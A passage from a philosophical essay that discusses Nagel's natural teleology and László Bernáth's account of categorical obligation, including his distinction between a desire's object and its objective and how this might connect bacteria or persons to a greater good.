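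Nagel's laws would give the good a way to influence what happens, but they wouldn't provide the right standard for judging a bacterium. If matter tends towards consciousness, bacteria were an early stage in that process, but a species of bacteria can stay much the same for a billion years without its members being defective.

László Bernáth raises a similar problem about moral obligation in *The Aporia of Categorical Obligations* (2023), where he asks how anything could bind people regardless of what they want. Captain Cook's sailors learned that men and women in the Pacific Islands could not eat together because it was taboo, but nobody could tell them why. Bernáth thinks the taboo gave the sailors no reason to obey, and would have given them none even if it were a Platonic fact "written in the sky". A fact about what we must do gives us a reason only if it connects with something we care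 about, and people can fail to care about almost anything.

Bernáth's solution, which he traces to Augustine, is that our desires aim at more than we realise. A man wants to make money, makes it, finds he isn't satisfied, and starts wanting to travel. Bernáth distinguishes the *object* of a desire, such as money or travel, from its *objective*, a much greater good at which the desire aims all along. People can change the objects of their desires, but if they can't change the objective, it could give them reasons they can't escape by wanting something else. Like Aquinas, Bernáth connects a person with a good beyond the person through something the person can't lack.

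The evidence for the objective is weaker than the idea itself. People may be restless because satisfaction fades, or because they want several things and getting one draws attention to the others. Natural selection could also have favoured ancestors who were never content for long. The account also depends on desire, so it can't be extended to bacteria as it stands. To connect a bacterium with the good, we would have to find something else in it that is directed beyond its present state, such as the inclination that Aquinas thought follows from a thing's form.
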